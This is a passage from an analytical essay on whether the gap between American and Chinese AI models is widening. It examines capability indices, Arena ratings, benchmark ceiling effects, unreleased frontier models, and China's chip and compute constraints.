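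The formula depends only on the difference between A and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes nothing. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in relation to other scores, and the scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

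Reducing a model's abilities to one number loses information. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The measured gap between two countries will similarly depend on which skills the benchmarks cover. The estimates are also imprecise. The 90 per cent intervals for the best models of mid-2026 are about six points wide, which is more than some of the gaps people want to measure.

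A deeper objection is that nobody knows whether each ECI point represents the same increase in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI points to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This is a serious problem for the score gap but not for the time lag, because the lag depends only on when one model matched another. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves the lag unchanged.

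Time horizons show the difference. Suppose the American leader stays 5 ECI points ahead, and that 5 points always doubles the time horizon. When the Chinese model can manage one-hour tasks, the American model can manage two-hour tasks. Later they reach eight and sixteen hours. The gap is constant in ECI points, but in hours it has grown from one to eight. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the gap is widening and both be reading the data correctly.

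### The same lag with a larger score gap

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has since risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When the frontier rises steadily, the score gap is simply its yearly growth multiplied by the lag in years:

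| Growth of the frontier | Time lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 7 months | 3.5 points |
| 14 points a year | 7 months | 8.2 points |
| 6 points a year | 10 months | 5.0 points |

Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. If that lag stayed constant while score growth sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, China would be no further behind in time, but the score gap would more than double, from 3.5 points to 8.2. By the rough conversion to time horizons, the American model would go from handling tasks 1.6 times as long as the Chinese model's to about three times as long.

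China can also appear to be catching up in points while falling further behind in time. If growth then slowed from 14 to 6 points a year while the lag grew from 7 months to 10, the score gap would eventually fall from 8.2 points to 5.0.

The gap would take seven months to grow from 3.5 points to 8.2. During those months China would still be repeating America's slower progress, so the gap would grow at 14 − 6 = 8 points a year. After that, both countries would improve at 14 points a year and the gap would stop growing. With the speed-up in September 2024, the widening would have ended around April 2025, nine months before Tang spoke. A score gap that was still widening in January 2026 would therefore require a second speed-up or a growing lag.

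Real progress is less regular than these straight lines. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and the best American model a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. By the formula, a Chinese model that matched GPT-4 in March 2024 would have been a year behind but only 0.3 points short. Under Epoch AI's one-point rule, it would have counted as level. Between December 2025 and late April 2026, the best American score rose from 155.1 to 161.7. A Chinese model that reached 155.1 at the end of that period would have been little more than four months behind but 6.6 points short. The lag is least reliable when the best score is barely rising, because a small error in a score can then change the lag by months.

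### How a benchmark's ceiling hides a gap

Most benchmarks have a top score of 100 per cent, and two strong models can both come close to it. On Epoch AI's figures for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a Chinese model at 141 ECI points would have an expected score of 28 per cent, and an American one at 149 would have an expected score of 68 per cent. If both models then gained 20 ECI points, their expected scores would rise to 96 and 99 per cent. The gap on the benchmark would shrink from 40 percentage points to about 3, though the models would still be 8 ECI points apart.

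The ceiling can even hide a growing gap. If the American model had gained 25 ECI points instead of 20, its lead would have grown from 8 points to 13, but it would have scored just under 100 per cent against the Chinese model's 96.

A test that is too hard has the same effect at the bottom of the scale. If both models were 20 ECI points weaker than at the start, they would score about 1 and 3 per cent. As two models improve together, a benchmark will first show them level, then far apart, then level again. Observers will report a widening gap if they see only the first half of this, or a closing one if they see only the second. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test can cover a wider range by mixing easy and hard questions, but it then has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

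Published scores show that a benchmark can understate the gap between models that score near its maximum. In the data that Epoch AI used to illustrate its index, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-4 scored 92, although GPT-4 was almost six ECI points stronger. OpenAI's o3 scored 84 per cent on a mock competition paper and GPT-5 scored 91, but on the much harder FrontierMath they scored 10 and 27 per cent. The same effect may have made the average gap look smaller in Zhipu's July 2025 comparison, if the top models had nearly solved any of its benchmarks.

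The ECI reduces this problem by giving more weight to benchmarks that still separate the models, but it cannot eliminate the problem because people must keep writing harder tests.

### What Arena points mean

Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. The method finds the ratings that best predict the votes. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the project's founders.

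If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50 per cent. *The Token Games* (2026) calculates that, in its own contests between models, a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a rate of about 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points about 91 per cent.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, put the best American model at 1,503 Arena points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model at 1,464. That 39-point lead means Arena voters should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The report also expressed the lead as 2.7 per cent and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

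A win rate of 56 per cent suggests that voters saw little difference, but the 2.7 per cent has no meaning. It comes from dividing the 39-point lead by 1,464, and Arena adds 1,000 points to every rating only so that the numbers resemble those in chess. Without the extra 1,000, the ratings would be 503 and 464, and the lead would be 8.4 per cent. If Arena added 1,500 instead, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does, the lead would be 2.0 per cent. The expected win rate is 56 per cent in all three cases. The percentage also falls as ratings rise, so a constant lead of 39 points would seem to shrink.

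*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) converts the points differently, using e (about 2.718) in place of 10, so 39 points give a win rate of only 52 per cent. Base 10 is the convention in chess, and *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) also uses it to interpret Arena's ratings.

Arena ratings have no maximum, but they can still show something like a ceiling effect. If most voters ask questions that both models answer well, the votes will split almost evenly, even if one model is much better at harder work.

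### China against the United States, and open against closed

Stanford HAI also compared the best closed model with the best open-weight one. In March 2026 that gap was 49 Arena points, ten more than the gap between the countries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led both comparisons. The best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5, at 1,454 points, while the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was not open-weight. Judging China by its open-weight models alone would therefore have overstated its gap with the United States by ten points.

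The two comparisons usually resemble each other because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model. In August 2024, an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, helped shrink the gap between closed and open-weight models on Arena to 7 points, so that narrowing did not mean China was catching up.

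### Resources and new methods

"Gap" can also refer to a difference in companies' resources, such as chips, money and researchers. Lin was describing this kind of gap when he said that American companies could put far more compute into research. A resource gap may affect future models, but it can grow while the gap between today's models shrinks, or the reverse. Whether a gap is widening can also depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. If American compute grew from 10 units to 100 and Chinese compute from 2 to 20, the ratio would stay at five to one while the difference rose from 8 units to 80.

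The gap could also be in originating new methods. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and R1 scores higher on the ECI than they do. Measured by time lag, that was a very good result for China, but DeepSeek was following an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. A country that copies every new method within a few months can keep its lag short for years, but to take and hold the lead it will eventually have to be the first to find a new method. This gap has no standard scale, so claims that it is widening are hard to test.

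### Which meanings fit Tang's words

Tang set out to correct a belief about the two countries' models, so he was comparing what Chinese and American models can do. A gap in resources therefore fits his warning poorly. He mentioned open and closed models only in giving his reason for the warning. A gap in new methods fits his later remark on the panel about research, but he did not say that this gap was growing.

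That leaves the score gap and the time lag, and it isn't clear from his wording which he meant. "Widening" suggests a distance, which is closer to the score gap. The score gap was widening if the best American models were improving faster than the best Chinese ones in January 2026. The time lag was widening only if Chinese models were improving more slowly than American models had from the same level, which is less likely if American progress has sped up since then.

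A constant seven-month lag would be enough to support his weaker remark that the gap "hasn't narrowed the way we imagined". On either measure, the answer also depends on whether F(t) stands for the best publicly available American model or the best American model, released or not.

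## The argument from closed and unreleased models, premise by premise

The only reason Tang gave for thinking that the gap might be widening was that most American models were closed. He left out most of the steps between that reason and his conclusion. Filled in, his argument is probably this:

1. Chinese laboratories publish their best models.
2. American laboratories keep their best models closed or unreleased.
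3. Public comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test.
4. So the visible gap is smaller than the real gap, which may be growing.

The last line makes claims about both the size of the gap and how it is changing. With some revisions, the premises support the first claim fairly well, but the second needs a further premise that Tang did not state.

Western researchers also worried about what public data leave out. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay on AI policy, argues that the real frontier is inside the companies, where each major model stays for months before its release. Later in January, the policy researcher Lennart Heim said, "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have" (quoted in Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

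### Chinese models that stayed closed

When Tang spoke, Chinese laboratories mostly published their best models, as Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek had done. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was an exception, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview soon became another. Alibaba had done more than any other company to supply the world with open-weight models. But in November it launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it said could rival the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and again withheld the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

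These exceptions weaken the argument only slightly, because testers can still score a closed Chinese model through its developer's service. For example, Arena's voters rated Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview without anyone downloading it.

Unreleased Chinese models would be a more serious problem, and there must be some, because every developer needs time between finishing a model and releasing it. Lin had hinted at one at the summit, and DeepSeek was apparently finishing another.

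There are reasons to think the Chinese margin is short, though any figure for it is a guess. scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones do, and that this could add a month to the gap. A company that is behind also has more to gain from releasing a model quickly, before a competitor matches or surpasses it.

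### What a closed model hides

If Tang meant "closed", as in ChinaTalk's translation, rather than "unreleased", as in eWeek's article, his argument is flawed because closed models do appear in public comparisons. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026 depends on being able to test both.

Developers of closed models do hide how they made them. Buck's essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, gives some examples. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, before Google's DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step.

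Buck doubts that companies have many such secrets left, because open-weight models aren't far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But Buck adds in a footnote that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models), in which case the scores understate how far behind the developers' methods are. Heim similarly told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger performance gap without distillation.

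So the closed reading partly supports a claim about methods, but Tang's warning was about models. Methods also may not stay secret for long, as DeepSeek showed when it soon released its own reasoning model after OpenAI did.

A closed model can also be a weaker version of one its developer has not released. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, expected companies to train a large model, withhold it because it was expensive to run and competitors might distil it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Testing the cheaper models would then reveal only part of the company's capabilities.

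Even with identical parameters, a company may get more out of a model than its customers do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that extra compute while a model is working can raise its performance far beyond what its training alone would suggest. They therefore want companies to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to unreleased models. Whether a company withholds a model or the extra compute, customers see only part of what it has. Tang's premise could support his argument only if it refers to what companies have not released, rather than just to closed models.

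### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented unreleased model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, came soon after Tang's speech. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called it the company's most capable model and reported a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores.

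For six weeks, an outsider comparing Chinese and American models would have missed Anthropic's best model, as the argument predicts. But after the announcement, people without access could learn a good deal about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic published many of its scores. From these, scaling01 estimated that the model would score 161 on the ECI, with a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was more capable than earlier frontier models, particularly in multi-step simulated attacks.

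Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws. The 90 per cent interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the jump was real but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead, by about three months.

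The advance in finding new flaws was less clear. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same level of spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

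Epoch AI's seven-month figure for Mythos Preview measures the model's distance from an earlier trend on one skill, which is different from the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. It does not show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the best Chinese model, or how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones.

In June, Anthropic (2026) released a newer model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, which was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted. Because the underlying model is the same, anyone who tests Fable 5 also learns much about Mythos 5, except in areas such as hacking where Fable 5 has extra safeguards. So outsiders can sometimes compare a restricted model with others even when they can't use it.

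### What other outsiders have seen

In October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's work rather than its scores. It posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

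Mathematicians can check these papers without using the model, so the papers are good evidence that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model. They help much less in judging how far ahead OpenAI was. Measuring any lead over China would require giving a Chinese model the same 4,000 problems, and even then the result would cover only mathematics.

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined performance data on unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

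METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers. That reason is understandable, but it means an American company most wants to hide the facts that are most useful for measuring America's hidden lead.

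Regulators learn a little more than the public does, because California requires developers to submit a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law does not specify what developers must disclose about the models themselves. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report benchmark scores for their internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If companies published those scores, outsiders could track how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones almost as easily as they track the gap between released American and Chinese models.

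The premise that public comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test is therefore a little too strong. Comparisons can include unreleased models, but they usually do so late, only partially, and with data the developer has chosen to share.

Comparisons of public models can also understate the gap when they use tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models* found that open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on held-out tests, but four to six months behind on tests with public questions, possibly because developers tune their models for questions they can see. Tang's conclusion about the size of the gap would then be right even if American companies had no stronger unreleased models.

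### The arithmetic of the unreleased margin

Let F and C be the scores of the best public American and Chinese models, as before, and let F\* and C\* be the scores of each country's best model, released or not. Then

F\* − C\* = (F − C) + (F\* − F) − (C\* − C).

The real gap equals the public gap plus the American unreleased margin minus the Chinese one. This is always true when the gaps and margins are measured in points. It is also true in months if each margin is steady and is defined as the time from when a company has a model of a given standard to when the public gets one as good.

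Suppose China's best public model has just reached a level that American companies' public models reached seven months ago. If the American companies had internal models at that level three months earlier, they first reached it ten months ago. But if Chinese companies' internal models are a month ahead of their public ones, the real gap is nine months.

| Public gap | American margin | Chinese margin | Real gap |
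|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 12 months |

If the American margin grew from three months to six while the other two numbers stayed the same, the real gap would widen from nine months to twelve, and no public ranking would show it. Tang seems to have had this situation in mind. But if the American margin had been six months all along, the real gap would have stayed at twelve months, much larger than the public gap but not widening.

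The missing premise is that the American margin is growing faster than the Chinese one. The statements "American models are mostly still closed" and "the US has many models that they have not released" do not show this, because they describe the situation at a single date. If both had been equally true a year earlier, they would give no reason to think that the gap had changed.

Even a growing margin doesn't prove that the real gap is widening, because the public gap may be shrinking at the same time. Suppose American companies wait three months longer before releasing each model. Their margin rises from three months to six, but the public gap falls from seven months to four, because the American models in the rankings are now older. The real gap is still 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months, even though observers would see China catching up and people inside the companies would see their hidden lead growing.

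Something like this may have happened in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best public American models on many benchmarks. scaling01 thinks K3 looked so good partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models while the legal position was uncertain. That would be a reason to distrust the apparent catch-up, but not evidence that China was falling further behind. The real gap widens only if American companies are developing better models faster than China can follow.

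The time lag also responds slowly to a hidden lead, because a new American model far above China's present level does not affect it. scaling01's preliminary estimate gave Kimi K3 an ECI score of 155.5, between two earlier American models, and put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Counting Mythos Preview did not change the lag.

To include Mythos Preview, scaling01 instead forecast when a Chinese model would reach 161. The trend pointed to March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a 90 per cent range of about nine to fourteen months. The central estimate is a little over twelve months if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff got the early version. This method can therefore reflect a new American lead at once, but only as a forecast, which will prove wrong if the next Chinese model is unexpectedly good.

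### Whether the unreleased margin is growing

The length of time between internal use and release gives a rough idea of the margin. For the models with usable dates, it varies a lot:

| Model | Time before release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 6 to 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 6 weeks to its announcement, 15 weeks to the release of Fable 5 |

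The delays in the table start from different events. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives six months for GPT-4, measured from when OpenAI's staff could use it, while Buck gives about seven, measured from the end of its main training. Buck's ten months for o1 start from the first sign of the Q\* project, which may have been a much cruder system. The end date for Mythos Preview is debatable because Anthropic has never released the model itself to the general public. I use Fable 5 because its ECI score of 160 is close to the estimate for Mythos Preview.

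The length of the delay also depends on the start date. The version that Anthropic's staff received in February was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than the one the company shared in April, and was close to GPT-5.5 on that skill, according to Epoch AI. The delay before Fable 5 was only nine weeks if counted from April.

On these figures, the margin was larger in 2023 and 2024 than in early 2026. Buck, writing after the announcement of Mythos Preview, thought that competition had made companies release most models soon after testing them, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He estimated that all of a company's inside knowledge was worth about as much to its employees as seeing two and a half months into the future.

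This weakens Tang's argument as of January 2026. The hidden American lead was real, but the best available evidence suggests that it had shrunk since the period when OpenAI had o1 but had not released it. If the public gap stayed the same, that would narrow the real gap. Tang may still have been right that the gap was widening, but probably not for the reason he gave.

His reason became better during the year. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and the American government then placed export controls on Fable 5 and restricted the release of GPT-5.6. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, warned that such delays were increasing the difference between internal and public models. In August, Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language item on why Anthropic and OpenAI "dare not release" stronger models reported the same view from Dylan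 Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel said that releases were slowing and that the gap between public and internal models was growing. (The item's main example is an Anthropic model called "Metis" that finished training in February, which may be a garbled reference to Mythos.)

The best measurement comes from a chart in METR's report. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average, with a range of 4.5 to 5.4 depending on the counting method. These points are on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes private tests, so they don't match the public scale exactly.

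*Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Mythos Preview, gives the growth rates needed to convert those points into months. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. With a change in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, the later rate was 28.8 points a year. A five-point gain therefore takes about four months at the old rate and two at the new one, so the three-month margin in the example above is realistic for one leading company.

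But Brinton's average doesn't show whether the margin was growing. The margin jumps when a company's staff get a new model and falls when the public gets one as good, so whether it seems to grow or shrink depends heavily on which dates one compares. In April it was about 8 points, judging by the difference between Mythos Preview and the best model Anthropic had released by February. A comparison ending there would have shown a dramatic widening. To find a trend, one would need a similar average for 2025, and for OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

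Faster progress can enlarge the margin in points even if the delay stays the same, just as it can enlarge the public score gap. With a three-month delay, the margin is about 4 points at the old pace and about 7 at the new one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, partly because AI was helping with the research, so this is a real possibility.

Companies could start waiting longer to release their models. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Buck also thinks competition could stop limiting the delay, because a company that gets well ahead by using its models to speed up its own research would face less pressure to release them.

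Safety may be another reason to withhold models. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies feared some internal models were too dangerous to release. The article, which draws on more than two dozen sources, also describes a widening gap, but between the power of AI and people's control over it. If companies never release such models, the margin between internal and public models won't shrink through release, as it usually does.

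Others want rules that would reduce the margin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days before that use begins. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, a company could still keep a finished model unreleased, but it could not use that model to build the next one.

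Withholding models may also slow Chinese developers, who can't distil a model whose answers they never see or use it to help with their own research. Withholding would then delay China's progress as well as hide part of the American lead. Dylan Patel thought that open-weight developers would find it harder to catch up for this or a similar reason. The effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which nobody outside them knows, and on how good the next public American model is. If Fable 5 is nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, most of what Chinese developers could have learned from Mythos Preview was available to them fifteen weeks later.

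## Whether unequal computing power makes the gap grow

On the panel later that day, Lin Junyang gave a possible reason why the gap Tang described might keep growing. In ChinaTalk's transcript, he says that American compute may exceed China's by "one to two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. He says American companies could put much of their compute into research, while Alibaba used the vast majority of its own to deliver services to customers.

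### Lin's argument about research compute

AI companies need chips to answer customers' questions, train the models they sell and run experiments. Experiments use a lot of compute because most new ideas fail, and an idea that works in a small model may not work in a large one. A company whose customers occupy most of its chips can test fewer ideas. Lin was therefore describing a research disadvantage larger than the difference in total compute.

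Suppose an American company has 100 units of compute and spends half of it on research, while a Chinese company has 5 units and spends a fifth on research:

| | American company | Chinese company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| Share spent on research | 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Research compute | 50 | 1 | 50 to 1 |

Suppose an American company has 20 times as much compute as a Chinese company and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company uses a fifth. The American company then has 50 times as much compute for research. These shares are illustrative, since Lin gave none for either country. If the Chinese company could also use half its compute for research, the gap in research compute would be 20-fold.

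Popularity can make a chip shortage worse, because every new user takes up chips. An American company can spend the extra revenue on more of them, but export controls limit what a Chinese company can buy. Ostrovsky reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and blamed the bans on chip shipments. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, thought that Chinese laboratories were short of both money and chips. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025.

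Yao Shunyu described how customers' spending could add to the American advantage. Suppose an employee has ten tasks a day, and the best model can do eight or nine of them while a weaker one can do five or six. The employee doesn't know which tasks the weaker model will get wrong and has to check them all. Many Americans therefore pay a premium for the best model, and Yao expected the difference between strong and weaker models in the business market to grow. The company with the best model would then have the most money to develop the next one.

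Releasing a model's weights can relieve some of this pressure. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. When another company runs an open-weight model for its own customers, the developer can keep its chips for research, but it may earn nothing from those customers. Alibaba benefits less from this than a start-up would, because selling cloud services is a large part of its business.

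National totals can also mislead. *Why America Wins*, a forecasting essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that the compute concentrated in a single project is what matters. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent. On those figures, OpenAI had five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, a ratio at or below the bottom of Lin's range. The essay adds that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did.

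### China's chip supply in 2026

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. According to the fuller report from Epoch AI, Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips to its American rival's 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip does roughly a seventh as much work on paper. Together, these differences give Huawei 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022, against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total.

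In a text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Both estimates fit Lin's range, but they cover only new chips from Chinese factories. Chinese companies also use foreign chips that they bought earlier, rent abroad or obtain through smugglers, so the difference in usable compute is smaller.

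Yao named production capacity as a main bottleneck, "especially lithography". A lithography machine that prints finer features fits more transistors onto the same area of silicon, so the chip can do more work. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can fit 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, while the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, can fit about 224 million. SMIC could fit more with its older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slow and expensive. Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced lithography machines made in China to make a difference until after 2030.

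For now, however, memory limits Huawei more than lithography does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory circuits so that data reaches the processor quickly. Chinese manufacturers produce little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and that another 750,000 will use a slower type. It expects processors to limit Huawei more than memory does by about 2028, when Yao's point about lithography would matter most.

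Yao also named software as a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the programming tools for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Developers can train models on these chips, but at a higher cost. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of a DeepSeek model.

The H200 decisions could ease the shortage more quickly than Huawei can. Ostrovsky reported in January 2026 that new American rules could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 of these Nvidia chips. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so 890,000 of them would roughly equal Huawei's entire output for the year in computing power. Huawei's chips and the H200s together would equal nearly 8 per cent of Nvidia's production, compared with 4 per cent for Huawei's alone. CFR's *China's AI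 Chip Deficit* considers a larger case, in which three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Beijing had its own reasons to hesitate, because cheap access to Nvidia's chips would take customers from Huawei. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200, and some companies later reportedly received conditional approval to buy it. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, officials told Chinese laboratories to answer users' requests with domestic chips while the government considered allowing H200s for advanced research. This division would address Lin's complaint by stopping customers from using up the chips researchers most want. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that H200 sales would help China in the short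 term without changing its push to make its own chips.

American companies have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic argues that the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up, and it competes with the companies that would receive the chips, including for the chips themselves. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, pointed out during a chip shortage in May that each chip exported to China leaves one fewer for American companies and their allies.

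Demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply in September, when Huawei put off selling its own chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Electricity is less of a problem, though having more of it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Yao counted electricity among China's strengths, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, also think that China's rapid expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap.

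A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia illustrates both China's supply of electricity and its shortage of computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of the campus for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on four buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and calculated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the computing power in operation was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

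Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Counting only the uncertainty about Horinger's capacity, the figure could be anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which they expect to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. The comparison matters mostly for the largest training runs, which are easier to do in one place. It matters less for research, because a company can run many smaller experiments at different sites.

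These figures show a large difference, but not necessarily a growing one. By number of chips, Huawei has been catching up, with its output rising from 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to about 25 per cent in 2026. Its prospects are worse in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, and the stock of foreign memory is running out. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output measured in computing power could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, widening the difference from 26-fold in 2026 to about a hundredfold.

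### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models can now help develop their successors. Yao raised this on the panel, saying that Claude had already written 95 per cent of the code for the Claude project. If better models make research faster, a company with a lead can use it to get further ahead.

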